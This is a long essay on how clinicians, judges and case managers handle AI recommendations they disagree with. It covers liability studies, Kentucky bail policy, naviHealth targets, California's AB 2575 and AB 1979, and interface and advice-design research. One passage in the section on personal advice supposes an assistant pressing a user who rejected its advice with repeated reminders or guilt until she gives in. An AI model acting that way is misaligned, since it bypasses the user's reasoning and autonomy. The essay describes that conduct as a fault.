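Even a nurse with clear authority to withhold the fluids has to consider what will happen to her if she is wrong. If she follows a bad alert and the man's lungs fill with fluid, she can point to the protocol, and the hospital and the developer share the blame. If she rejects a good alert and he dies of sepsis, there is a record that the system warned her and she cancelled the warning. If she rejects a bad alert, he recovers and probably nobody notices.

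Suppose an alert recommends fluids for a patient. The clinician would lose 2 points in money, worry and reputation if she were blamed for following a wrong alert, and 10 if she were blamed for rejecting a right one. If p is the chance that the alert is wrong, her expected loss is 2p if she follows it and 10 × (1 − p) if she rejects it, so rejecting it is better for her only when p is above 10/12, or about 83 per cent. If both errors would harm the patient equally, he is better off without the fluids once p passes 50 per cent. Between those two figures, no rule stops her from rejecting the alert for his sake, but she takes a personal risk if she does.

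### What mock jurors decide

Researchers can seldom observe this asymmetry in court because most malpractice cases settle privately. A team led from Brown University instead asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes five versions of each case, which differed only in what participants learned about the AI. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

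| What participants learned | Against the radiologist, brain bleed | Against the radiologist, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

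Rejecting a correct flag clearly counted against the radiologist. The evidence that agreeing with a wrong AI helps the radiologist is weaker. In the brain bleed case, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist fell from 56.3 to 50 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. It fell to about a third only when participants also learned that the AI rarely misses a bleed. They may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been hard to see.

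Disclosing the AI's error rate also helped the radiologist who had rejected a flag. In the brain bleed case, telling people that half the flags were false alarms removed the whole penalty, but in the cancer case it lowered the share who sided against the radiologist by less than six percentage points. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, suspects that people think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect" until someone gives them its error rate. A hospital that wants to protect its radiologists therefore has to measure how often its software raises false alarms, so that their lawyers can present the figure.

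An earlier experiment gives more support to the idea that following advice offers protection. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants held the doctor less liable for accepting than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit. Doctors usually protect themselves by doing what most colleagues would do, but this protection seems to weaken when an AI has advised something else.

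In these experiments, people read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. The percentages are shares of individuals, so they don't show how often a doctor would lose a case. But they may matter to lawyers, who have to guess what jurors will think when deciding whether to settle.

People also consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins University researchers cited in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). The researchers attributed this to the belief that the human operator controls how the technology is used. This belief makes the user what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

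A radiologist can avoid this risk by ordering another scan whenever the AI flags something. Suppose she is 98 per cent sure that a certain kind of flag is false. Following up 100 such flags would find about two brain bleeds and give 98 people a scan they didn't need. That might be a good policy for something as dangerous as a bleed, but not for a condition that is rarely serious. Fear of a lawsuit pushes her towards the scan in both cases, because she would be the one sued and other people would pay for the scans. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with [the AI] is too high", and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests.

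### Reading the scan twice

The same group found that a radiologist can reduce the penalty by reading the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. In a study published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result, and concluded both times that there was no bleed. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided against the radiologist who read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) for the one who read it twice. The second figure is close to the result for a radiologist who had no AI.

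Both radiologists made the same mistake, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. The researchers did not test why participants judged the radiologists differently. Perhaps the first reading showed that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion, which made disagreeing with the AI look like a considered judgment instead of carelessness.

A second reading takes time, however. If it takes two minutes, a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day needs two more hours. Rereading only the flagged scans would be quicker, but it would not help patients whose bleeds the AI also missed. The researchers also don't know whether reading twice would protect the radiologist in those cases. A hospital that wants its radiologists to feel free to disagree with the AI therefore has to give them time for this, or they will have to choose between finishing the day's scans and protecting themselves.

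### A judge's protection

Studies of mock jurors can show how the public assigns blame, but not whether professionals change their decisions to avoid it. The best evidence on that comes from Kentucky bail hearings from 2011 to 2013, which Albright (2025) studied in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Judges could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not require money for release if the predicted risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating the risk stayed the same.

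With the new recommendations, lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by 50 per cent in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, where judges received no such recommendation. If algorithms affect judges only by giving them information, the recommendations should have changed nothing.

Part of that increase could have occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80 per cent of cases, and concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, such as past convictions or missed hearings. The predictions could have given judges little new information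 about these people, yet the share who received lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation bears less of the blame for a visible mistake, such as releasing a defendant who is then arrested again, because whoever wrote the policy shares it. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the data contain no direct evidence of the judges' motives. Some judges may have taken the recommendation as an instruction, or as the state's considered view of when money bail is appropriate. Albright also cites a formal model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) in which recommendations change what decision-makers prefer as well as what they believe.

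If Albright is right, the recommendation gave cover to Kentucky judges who had long wanted to release low-risk defendants without money bail but feared bad publicity. It also made requiring bail harder for judges who thought such a defendant dangerous, because they now had to depart from the policy to do so. This may well have been an improvement, since money bail keeps people in jail because they are poor. But a recommendation to detain would give the same protection to officials who locked people up unnecessarily. Whoever writes the recommendation therefore has considerable power over users, even if users remain entirely free to reject it.

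### Targets

Employers can deter deviation without forbidding it. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that managed care after hospital stays for people in Medicare Advantage plans. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how many days a patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. According to STAT, managers told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, down from 3 per cent, and staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide for staff and families, and that it did not use the tool to decide coverage.

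One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so if the target applied to each patient, staff could not add even one day without missing it. If it applied to the average across a caseload, a case manager with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, could add ten days in total. After that, she could give one patient more time only by giving another less. In either case, she might know that a patient could not yet climb the stairs to his flat and still have a strong reason to end his stay on the predicted day.

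A target of this kind rewards a high adherence rate, which does not show whether users follow the right recommendations. It also distorts the evidence the company needs to check its software. If staff discharge nearly everyone on the predicted day, the predictions will look accurate whether or not patients were ready to leave.

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it had used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The families say their plan documents promised decisions by doctors and other clinical staff. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true. The case concerns what the insurer owes its patients, so a win for the families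 would not directly protect an employee who approved more days of care than nH Predict predicted.

### California's attempt to protect overrides

In 2026 California's legislature passed Assemblymember Liz Ortega's AB 2575, a bill meant to protect health workers who override AI. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) provides the final text.

The bill would have forbidden employers to retaliate against workers who provide direct patient care "based solely on" their decision to override or rely on an AI system's clinical advice. A hospital could not have punished the nurse merely for withholding the fluids that the alert recommended, or for trusting the alert and giving them. She would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow the hospital's written procedures, but a policy that required workers to accept the system's output, or not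 to override it, would not have counted as one of those procedures.

Employers would still have had ways around the ban. The hospital could not have disciplined the nurse for breaking a rule to give fluids "whenever the alert fires", but it probably could have for breaking a rule to give them to any patient with low blood pressure and a suspected infection, because that rule doesn't mention the software. The ban would also have covered only discipline imposed "solely" for an override, so if the hospital had disciplined her for late paperwork as well, it could have argued that the override was not the only reason.

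A second part of the bill concerned lawsuits by patients, in which a user's freedom to reject advice can protect the company that gave it. When software gives bad advice and a nurse follows it, the hospital and the developer might argue that her failure to override it was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between their conduct and the harm. If a court accepts this, they owe nothing. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a related result in Alabama, where a patient's death led to a lawsuit over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

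AB 2575 would have barred the superseding-cause defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. They could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault. A jury could have assigned her 20 per cent of the fault, for example, but could not have excused the hospital altogether on the ground that she should have stopped the machine. Defendants could also have shown that they took precautions, such as clear warnings about the system's limits. The bill would not have changed malpractice suits against individual clinicians.

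The nurses argued that they already catch these systems' errors and should not have to risk their jobs to do so. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, the president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" and said that employers wanted machines to overrule them. The state licenses nurses to use their judgment, so in Reding's view it should trust them when they disagree with software. Wells and Park (2026) support part of this case in *AI Comes for Nursing*, reporting that employers often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

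In California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition of physicians, hospitals, health plans and life science companies argued that the bill would let a worker override potentially life-saving information without review or supervision. It said a hospital could be liable for retaliation if it responded to patient harm with discipline or peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's errors. The coalition also objected to the paperwork, which it said would fall most heavily on hospitals with the least money.

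The coalition wrote on 18 August, and legislators amended the bill three more times that month. An earlier version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), would have required hospitals to provide an inventory of their systems on request, with summaries of how each one worked and how its developers had validated it. The final bill dropped these duties, so the objection to paperwork no longer applied.

The objection about discipline is harder to dismiss. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* describes the bill as a ban on adverse action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This is accurate if the hospital's only complaint is that the worker overrode the system. But if a nurse cancels ten sepsis alerts in a month without examining any of the patients, the hospital could still discipline her for failing to examine them, because that falls below the standard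 of care.

The bill would have been a greater disadvantage to hospitals with good software. A hospital with strong evidence that nurses' overrides harmed more patients than they helped could have trained its nurses and tried to persuade them not to override the software, but it could not have enforced a rule against it. The bill made no exception for systems that had proved better than the people using them, and defenders of strict rules would consider that its main fault.

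### The veto and AB 1979

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the retaliation rules would make the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The veto message did not discuss the part of the bill about lawsuits.

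The final bill had tried to meet this objection by stating that the commissioner had to decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. In practice, these two questions are hard to separate. If the hospital says it suspended the nurse because she missed obvious signs of septic shock, the commissioner has to judge whether that is the real reason, which is hard without some idea of what a competent nurse would have noticed.

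The commissioner could have relied partly on evidence that takes no medical training to assess, such as how the hospital had treated nurses who withheld fluids when no alert had fired. If it had never suspended any of them, the override was probably the real reason for the suspension. A future bill could also let the commissioner ask the nursing board for an opinion. Newsom's objection therefore supports changing how the protection works more than it supports having no protection.

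In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, National Nurses United said that the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses who override unsafe artificial intelligence". The veto left the law unchanged, but nurses who had hoped for protection did not get it. A hospital may still punish an override unless another law or a union contract prevents it.

On the same day, Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions wanted, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). One of them, AB 1979, also concerns clinical judgment. It requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when an AI system informs their care. It also prohibits hospitals and clinics from letting AI independently perform work that the law reserves for licensed people.

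The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows that in July legislators removed AB 1979's duty to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output. Opponents had complained that the bill was too rigid and did not distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces it.

California requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve a nurse's judgment, but it does not clearly protect her when she uses that judgment to disagree with an AI recommendation. A nurse disciplined for an override could argue that her hospital had not taken those steps. Her argument would be strong against a hospital that suspended everyone who cancelled an alert. A single suspension would be harder to challenge, because AB 1979 doesn't define which steps are reasonable and she cannot file the retaliation complaint that AB 2575 would have created.

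### What doctors are asking for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American physicians, has focused on lawsuits rather than discipline. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, describes a brief in which the AMA assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. The AMA argued that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control.

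Later in November, the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance. The AMA wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harm caused by particular products they require doctors to use. In one of the AMA's examples, reported by Bettelheim, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor cannot check what information it used.

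The rule about required products follows the principle that whoever has control should bear the blame. It would also give hospitals a financial reason to test a system before requiring its use. Disclosing the software's error rate would help doctors who disagree with it, since mock jurors were more lenient once they knew the rate.

The liability shield could have the opposite effect. It would protect a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation, because the AI product contributed to the injury. It probably wouldn't protect a doctor who rejected a right recommendation, because the injury came from ignoring the product's advice. With the equivalent change in the example at the start, the nurse would lose nothing for following a wrong alert, instead of 2 points, but would still lose 10 for rejecting a right one. She would have no selfish reason to reject any alert, however doubtful. Utah's draft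 presumption for clinicians creates a milder version of the same incentive.

Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting clinicians equally whether they follow or reject advice, provided they examined the patient and recorded a reason that was sound on the facts available at the time. A nurse who wrote "dialysis catheter, no kidney results" before withholding the fluids would then have the same protection as one who found no catheter and gave the fluids.

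## How the interface should handle disagreement

A nurse who withholds fluids when an AI alert recommends them needs somewhere to record her reason. The interface also affects whether she rejects the recommendation at all, because its designers choose whether she sees the alert before forming her own view, how certain it looks, and how much work it takes to reject it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

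If the alert appears as soon as the nurse opens the record, she starts from the idea that the man has sepsis. The hospital could ask for her own impression before showing the alert. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think about a decision before they can continue. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI, for example in checklists.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three alternatives to showing an AI's suggestion immediately, using 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

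| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions prevented some errors, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy rose by only about 1 point. About a quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, so the 19-point gain on those should have raised the total by almost 5 points. The smaller rise suggests that people who had to think first also rejected some good advice. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a short delay.

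Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average they did not like them significantly less, but those who enjoy demanding mental work liked them less and also gained the most from them. When the AI was wrong, the share of this group's answers that were right about both the ingredient and its replacement rose from 2 to 11 per cent. The other participants' share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. A hospital that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore drop the version that helps users catch more errors.

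Judging first can also make people cling to their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. For example, if people at one level of confidence switched half the time, people one point higher would switch about 37 per cent of the time. The analysis was exploratory and included only 27 people, but it controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so confidence seems to have made people less likely to switch even when they were wrong.

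Asking users for their own judgment before showing the AI's recommendation matters most where they have expertise and a few minutes to spare, as radiologists often do. Radiologists who read the scan first also seem to be blamed less for disagreeing with the AI. In an emergency department, the software could ask for a single tap, such as "infection likely", "unlikely" or "unsure". It should not hold the alert back for long, because a nurse busy with another patient may not open the record at all.

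### Showing doubt and reasons

An interface can show a confidence figure to help users judge when to doubt the advice. In the meal experiment, participants who saw one whenever the AI was uncertain did no better than those who saw only the explanation. An interface can also show more than one answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this by showing people the AI's two best answers on 122 questions where it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

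Doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did better when they saw cues about how far to trust each recommendation. Such a cue can help only if it differs between right and wrong advice. "80 per cent confident" would mislead a nurse if the model were just as confident about dialysis patients, whose treatment it often gets wrong. A specific reason for doubt, such as "no kidney results on record", is more useful because it shows her what to check.

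### What each button costs

Friction is a step, delay or demand for reasons that makes one choice harder than another. Suppose a nurse receives 30 alerts in a shift and would accept 20 and reject 10 if she judged each on its merits. Three of the 30 recommend treatments that could seriously harm a patient. Accepting takes one click, and writing a reason takes 40 seconds.

| When the software demands a reason | Reasons per shift | Time |
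|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | None |
| Only for rejections | 10 | 6 min 40 s |
| For every decision | 30 | 20 min |
| For every decision about a dangerous treatment | 3 | 2 min |

Under the second rule, the interface favours agreement because she can save almost seven minutes by accepting everything. On a busy night, she will probably accept alerts she only half doubts. The labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite found that extra effort had the same effect. The hospital might then take the high adherence rate as proof that the alerts were good.

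Not asking for reasons would remove the bias, but written reasons can protect the nurse if the patient later sues, and the hospital learns from them what the software is missing. Asking for reasons whether nurses accept or override an alert is fairer and produces better evidence, because the hospital also learns what people checked before they accepted a wrong alert. But this would take 20 minutes a shift, and most nurses would soon just paste in "clinically appropriate".

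The last rule is the best of the four for most hospitals. Treatments should be classed as dangerous by the harm a mistake would do, not by the model's confidence, or the interface would skip the question when the model is confident but wrong. A short menu with "on dialysis" as one option would cut the 40 seconds to two or three.

Making a recommendation harder to reject than to accept, or the reverse, is sometimes justified. If tests show that users' rejections do more harm than good, a deployer may want to make rejecting harder without forbidding it. If a treatment can't be undone, the deployer may want to add a step before acceptance. In many systems, though, the difference is probably unintended and exists only because a programmer added a text box to one button and not the other. Deployers should choose any such difference deliberately and tell users about it.

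Who reads the reasons also matters. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers accepted about 14 per cent fewer AI recommendations when an evaluator from human resources could see how much they relied on the AI. Staff at naviHealth, by contrast, had reason to follow the software because managers tracked how far they deviated from it. A hospital that wants honest reasons could send them to the team that maintains the software instead of the nurse's manager.

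### Leaving out the accept button

People who check many decisions in a row may need a different interface. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had grading experience. An AI had marked 82 student answers, and participants had 20 minutes to check its marks, about 15 seconds per answer.

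Most participants started to regrade everything themselves, which they found slow and frustrating. One said the layout had sent them back to "old habits of grading exams". When the groups designed their own interfaces on paper, two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers and kept a single button to finish the task. The researchers suggest including a button to change a grade but none to accept one, so that overseers don't feel they must rule on every answer. The groups also wanted to sort the answers so they could start with borderline fails or the answers the AI was least sure about.

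This is a sensible way to spend 20 minutes, but it counts silence as agreement. Under Utah's draft law, that would not qualify as meaningful review of a clinical decision. The approach is easier to defend for exam grades, because a student can appeal before much harm is done.

The workshops also suggest that some kinds of disagreement feel worse than others. One participant who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking marks away from students. Another, who looked for students the AI had failed unfairly, enjoyed the work more. If that is typical, overseers who choose their own cases will correct harsh errors more often than generous ones. A deployer that cares about both would have to assign some of each.

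### Adjusting the advice

Users can also disagree by changing a recommendation slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict pupils' test results and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts or rely on their own. They wanted some control over the model's forecasts but cared little about how much. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, the option to move forecasts by only 2 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from roughly half to about 70 per cent.

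Sele and Chugunova's similar experiment, in which the freedom to change forecasts made them slightly worse, does not contradict this. About two thirds of their participants chose the model's recommendations over another person's, so most were already willing to use the model. Letting people adjust advice helps if they would otherwise ignore it, but may do slight harm if they would have followed it anyway.

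A small range of adjustment also can't fix a large error. If the software let the nurse reduce the fluids by up to a tenth, she might feel more in control and use it more willingly, but the man would still get nearly the full volume. Designers who offer a slider should therefore keep a button for rejecting the recommendation outright.

### Asking questions

A forcing function can also require users to examine the content of the advice. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people using AI for writing tasks. The AI first produced a plan of the steps it would take. Before reviewing the resulting draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

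The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions may have been ineffective or even harmful. Users rated the "what if" question as more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design by user ratings.

For the sepsis alert, a question about assumptions might be "This treatment assumes that the patient can clear the fluid. Can he?" A nurse who has seen the catheter would know the answer. Asking "What if you gave half the volume?" would direct her attention to the dose rather than his kidneys.

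Some systems help users reach a decision without recommending one. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, describe two such designs. A "reflection machine" uses the data and the user's own analysis to generate questions that test her reasoning. "Evaluative AI" lists the evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the conclusion to her. They argue that people who must judge before seeing a recommendation still have to work backwards from an analysis they took no part in.

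These designs give no recommendation, so the nurse cannot simply accept one. But Holmberg and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and a list of evidence can favour one answer without stating it. Answering questions also takes time. If software can detect that a man is probably septic, it should show the nurse that plainly and soon. Holmberg and colleagues accept that a high level of automation may be better when time is short. A reflection machine would suit a doctor planning cancer treatment over several weeks.

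### After a rejection

Once the nurse has rejected the fluids, the software has to do something next. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sets out six levels of intervention, ordered by how much planning they demand of the user. In the sepsis case, they might look like this:

| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
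| 1 | Rejects the advice until new information arrives or a deadline passes | Holds the fluids until the kidney results are back |
| 2 | Rejects or changes this decision | Orders a smaller volume |
| 3 | Changes the data or rules for this case | Enters "on dialysis" so that the software recalculates |
| 4 | Changes a setting to see what happens | Raises the threshold to see if the alert would still fire |
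| 5 | Changes the rules for some future cases | Suspends fluid recommendations for dialysis patients this week |
| 6 | Changes several linked decisions and watches for side effects | Delays several patients' treatment while pumps are scarce |

Many alerts offer only the first two levels. The third is often better, because correcting the record also corrects later recommendations for the same patient. The fifth and sixth affect patients the nurse may never meet, so a hospital would probably reserve them for senior staff. Herrmann likewise expects managers to decide who may intervene and how. The levels come from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments, and Herrmann knows of no complete interface built this way.

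Every intervention in the scheme is temporary, unlike an emergency stop or a permanent change to the system. Herrmann gives the example of lorry drivers who switch off their automatic braking near motorway slip roads, where merging cars trigger it, and then forget to switch it on again. A button that paused the automatic braking briefly would prevent this. Similarly, a nurse who rejects one alert should not have to silence the software for the rest of the patient's stay.

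The hospital then has to decide when the alert may return. If it reappears every ten minutes with the same data, she will either give in or learn to click it away, but if it never reappears, she may miss a real infection that develops overnight. The alert should return when something relevant has changed, such as a new fever or blood result, and the screen should show what changed. If nurses keep rejecting the same recommendation for the same reason, the hospital should change the protocol so that they no longer have to correct the recommendation one patient at a time.

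Users also want to know whether their corrections had any effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI assistant, and gave feedback on at least five a week. The tutors found the task repetitive, and their biggest worry was that they couldn't see whether their feedback changed the assistant.

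After two months, the researchers added several features to the interface. A filter for choosing which conversations to review made the work less dull, and a page for sharing odd or interesting cases gave the tutors a sense of community. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect the tutors' feedback, but the tutors still doubted that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing link between people's corrections and the system's behaviour. One tutor wanted to rate answers with a thumbs up or down and write comments only where needed, which is close to requiring reasons only in serious cases.

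Eight tutors at one university are a small sample, and they reviewed conversations afterwards, while the nurse decides on the spot. But she would have the same complaint if she entered "on dialysis" twenty times and the alert never improved. A monthly note on which rejections had led to changes would give her a reason to keep explaining hers.

### Advice about one's own life

When a chatbot advises someone about her own affairs and she rejects the advice, it can respond in conversation. Suppose the woman who declined a statin had been talking to a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude and then asked it for help with her diet instead.

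OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance on how models should behave around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, meaning models should help people pursue what matters to them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be settling moral questions for everyone.

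Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may voice concerns about a choice but should then respect it. The constitution also tells Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing, which it acknowledges can conflict with their autonomy. If a legal activity would endanger only the person who chose it, Claude should generally favour autonomy. Claude must not influence people by means that bypass their reason.

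OpenAI therefore starts from what the user wants, while Anthropic asks the model to weigh her welfare against her freedom and usually favour her freedom. In the statin case, both approaches lead the assistant to do much the same thing. It should make sure she understands the risk, say once that it still recommends the drug, if it does, and help with the diet.

An assistant that voices a concern about a user's diet gives her a reason she can weigh and reject. It presses her if it keeps trying to get her to agree after she has rejected that reason, for example by repeating the point, making her feel guilty or giving her worse help with the diet. Suppose each reminder had a 20 per cent chance of making her give in. After five reminders, the chance that she had given in would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, even though she had learned nothing new since the first. An assistant that remembers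 past conversations could spread those reminders over a year.

When a user refuses statins, the assistant may raise the subject again if she reports chest pain or a new cholesterol result, or if she asks. It can also defer too much, by telling her that statins hardly work when she seems to want to hear that. Her refusal is a good reason to change what the assistant helps her with, but it is not evidence about the drug, so it should not change the assistant's estimate of the benefit.

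Harder cases need more guidance than these principles give. If a user ignores advice to call an ambulance for crushing chest pain, one polite warning seems too little, because she may be confused or frightened and has only minutes to change her mind. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

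The nurse's refusal differs from the woman's because the patient bears the risk. If the software still indicates danger after the nurse has given her reason, the hospital may be right to do more than warn her once. It should then notify a physician who can examine the patient, because repeating the alert until the nurse gives in would add no new information about him.

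## How to design advice that users may not follow

Users who are free to deviate from a system's recommendations will not follow all of them, and this can change what the system should recommend. Designers usually choose recommendations as if users would follow every one.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe users by an adherence level, θ. A user follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what she would have done out of habit. The result is a mixture:

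policy carried out = θ × advised policy + (1 − θ) × habitual policy

If the probability θ that a user follows advice is fixed, it does not affect which advice is best for a single decision. Suppose one treatment is worth 80 points to a patient, another is worth 70, and the doctor's usual choice is worth 50. If θ is 0.6, recommending the better treatment yields 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 points on average, and recommending the other yields 62. A lower θ narrows the gap, but recommending the better treatment is never worse. The same holds for a series of unrelated patients.

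### When the best decision is bad advice

When the value of one decision depends on a later one, the best recommendation depends on how often users will follow the later advice. Suppose treatment A is worth 100 with the right follow-up and nothing without it, while treatment B is worth 70 regardless. The system also advises on follow-up, but doctors take that advice only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise get the follow-up wrong. A is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average, so the system should advise B. It should advise A only if doctors take the follow-up advice more than 70 per cent of the time.

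A system that ignores the chance that users won't follow its advice can be worse than no system. Suppose doctors used to give everyone B, and now follow each piece of advice 60 per cent of the time. If the system advises A, 40 per cent of patients still get B, worth 70, and 60 per cent get A, worth 60 on average. The overall average is 64, down from 70 before the system. Following the advice has put doctors in a situation that their habits did not prepare them for, such as managing a drug they had never prescribed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that in the worst cases there is no limit to the loss. Advice that takes adherence into account avoids this loss, at least in their model, because the system can always recommend what users already do.

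The size of the loss depends on those habits. In a simulation of patients whose health could gradually worsen, ignoring adherence left the result up to 6.5 per cent below the best achievable if doctors habitually gave a low dose, but made almost no difference if they habitually gave a high one. In a simulation of machine repairs, the shortfall was up to 13 per cent if operators habitually made no repairs. A hospital therefore needs to know what its staff do when they reject advice, as well as how often they reject it. It does not need an exact figure for θ, because a cautious designer can plan for the lowest plausible value.

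In the model, a deviation is a return to habit, unrelated to whether the advice was right. This describes a doctor who forgets a follow-up appointment, but not a nurse who withholds fluids because she has seen a dialysis catheter. A designer who applied the model to the nurse would plan around her refusals as if they were lapses.

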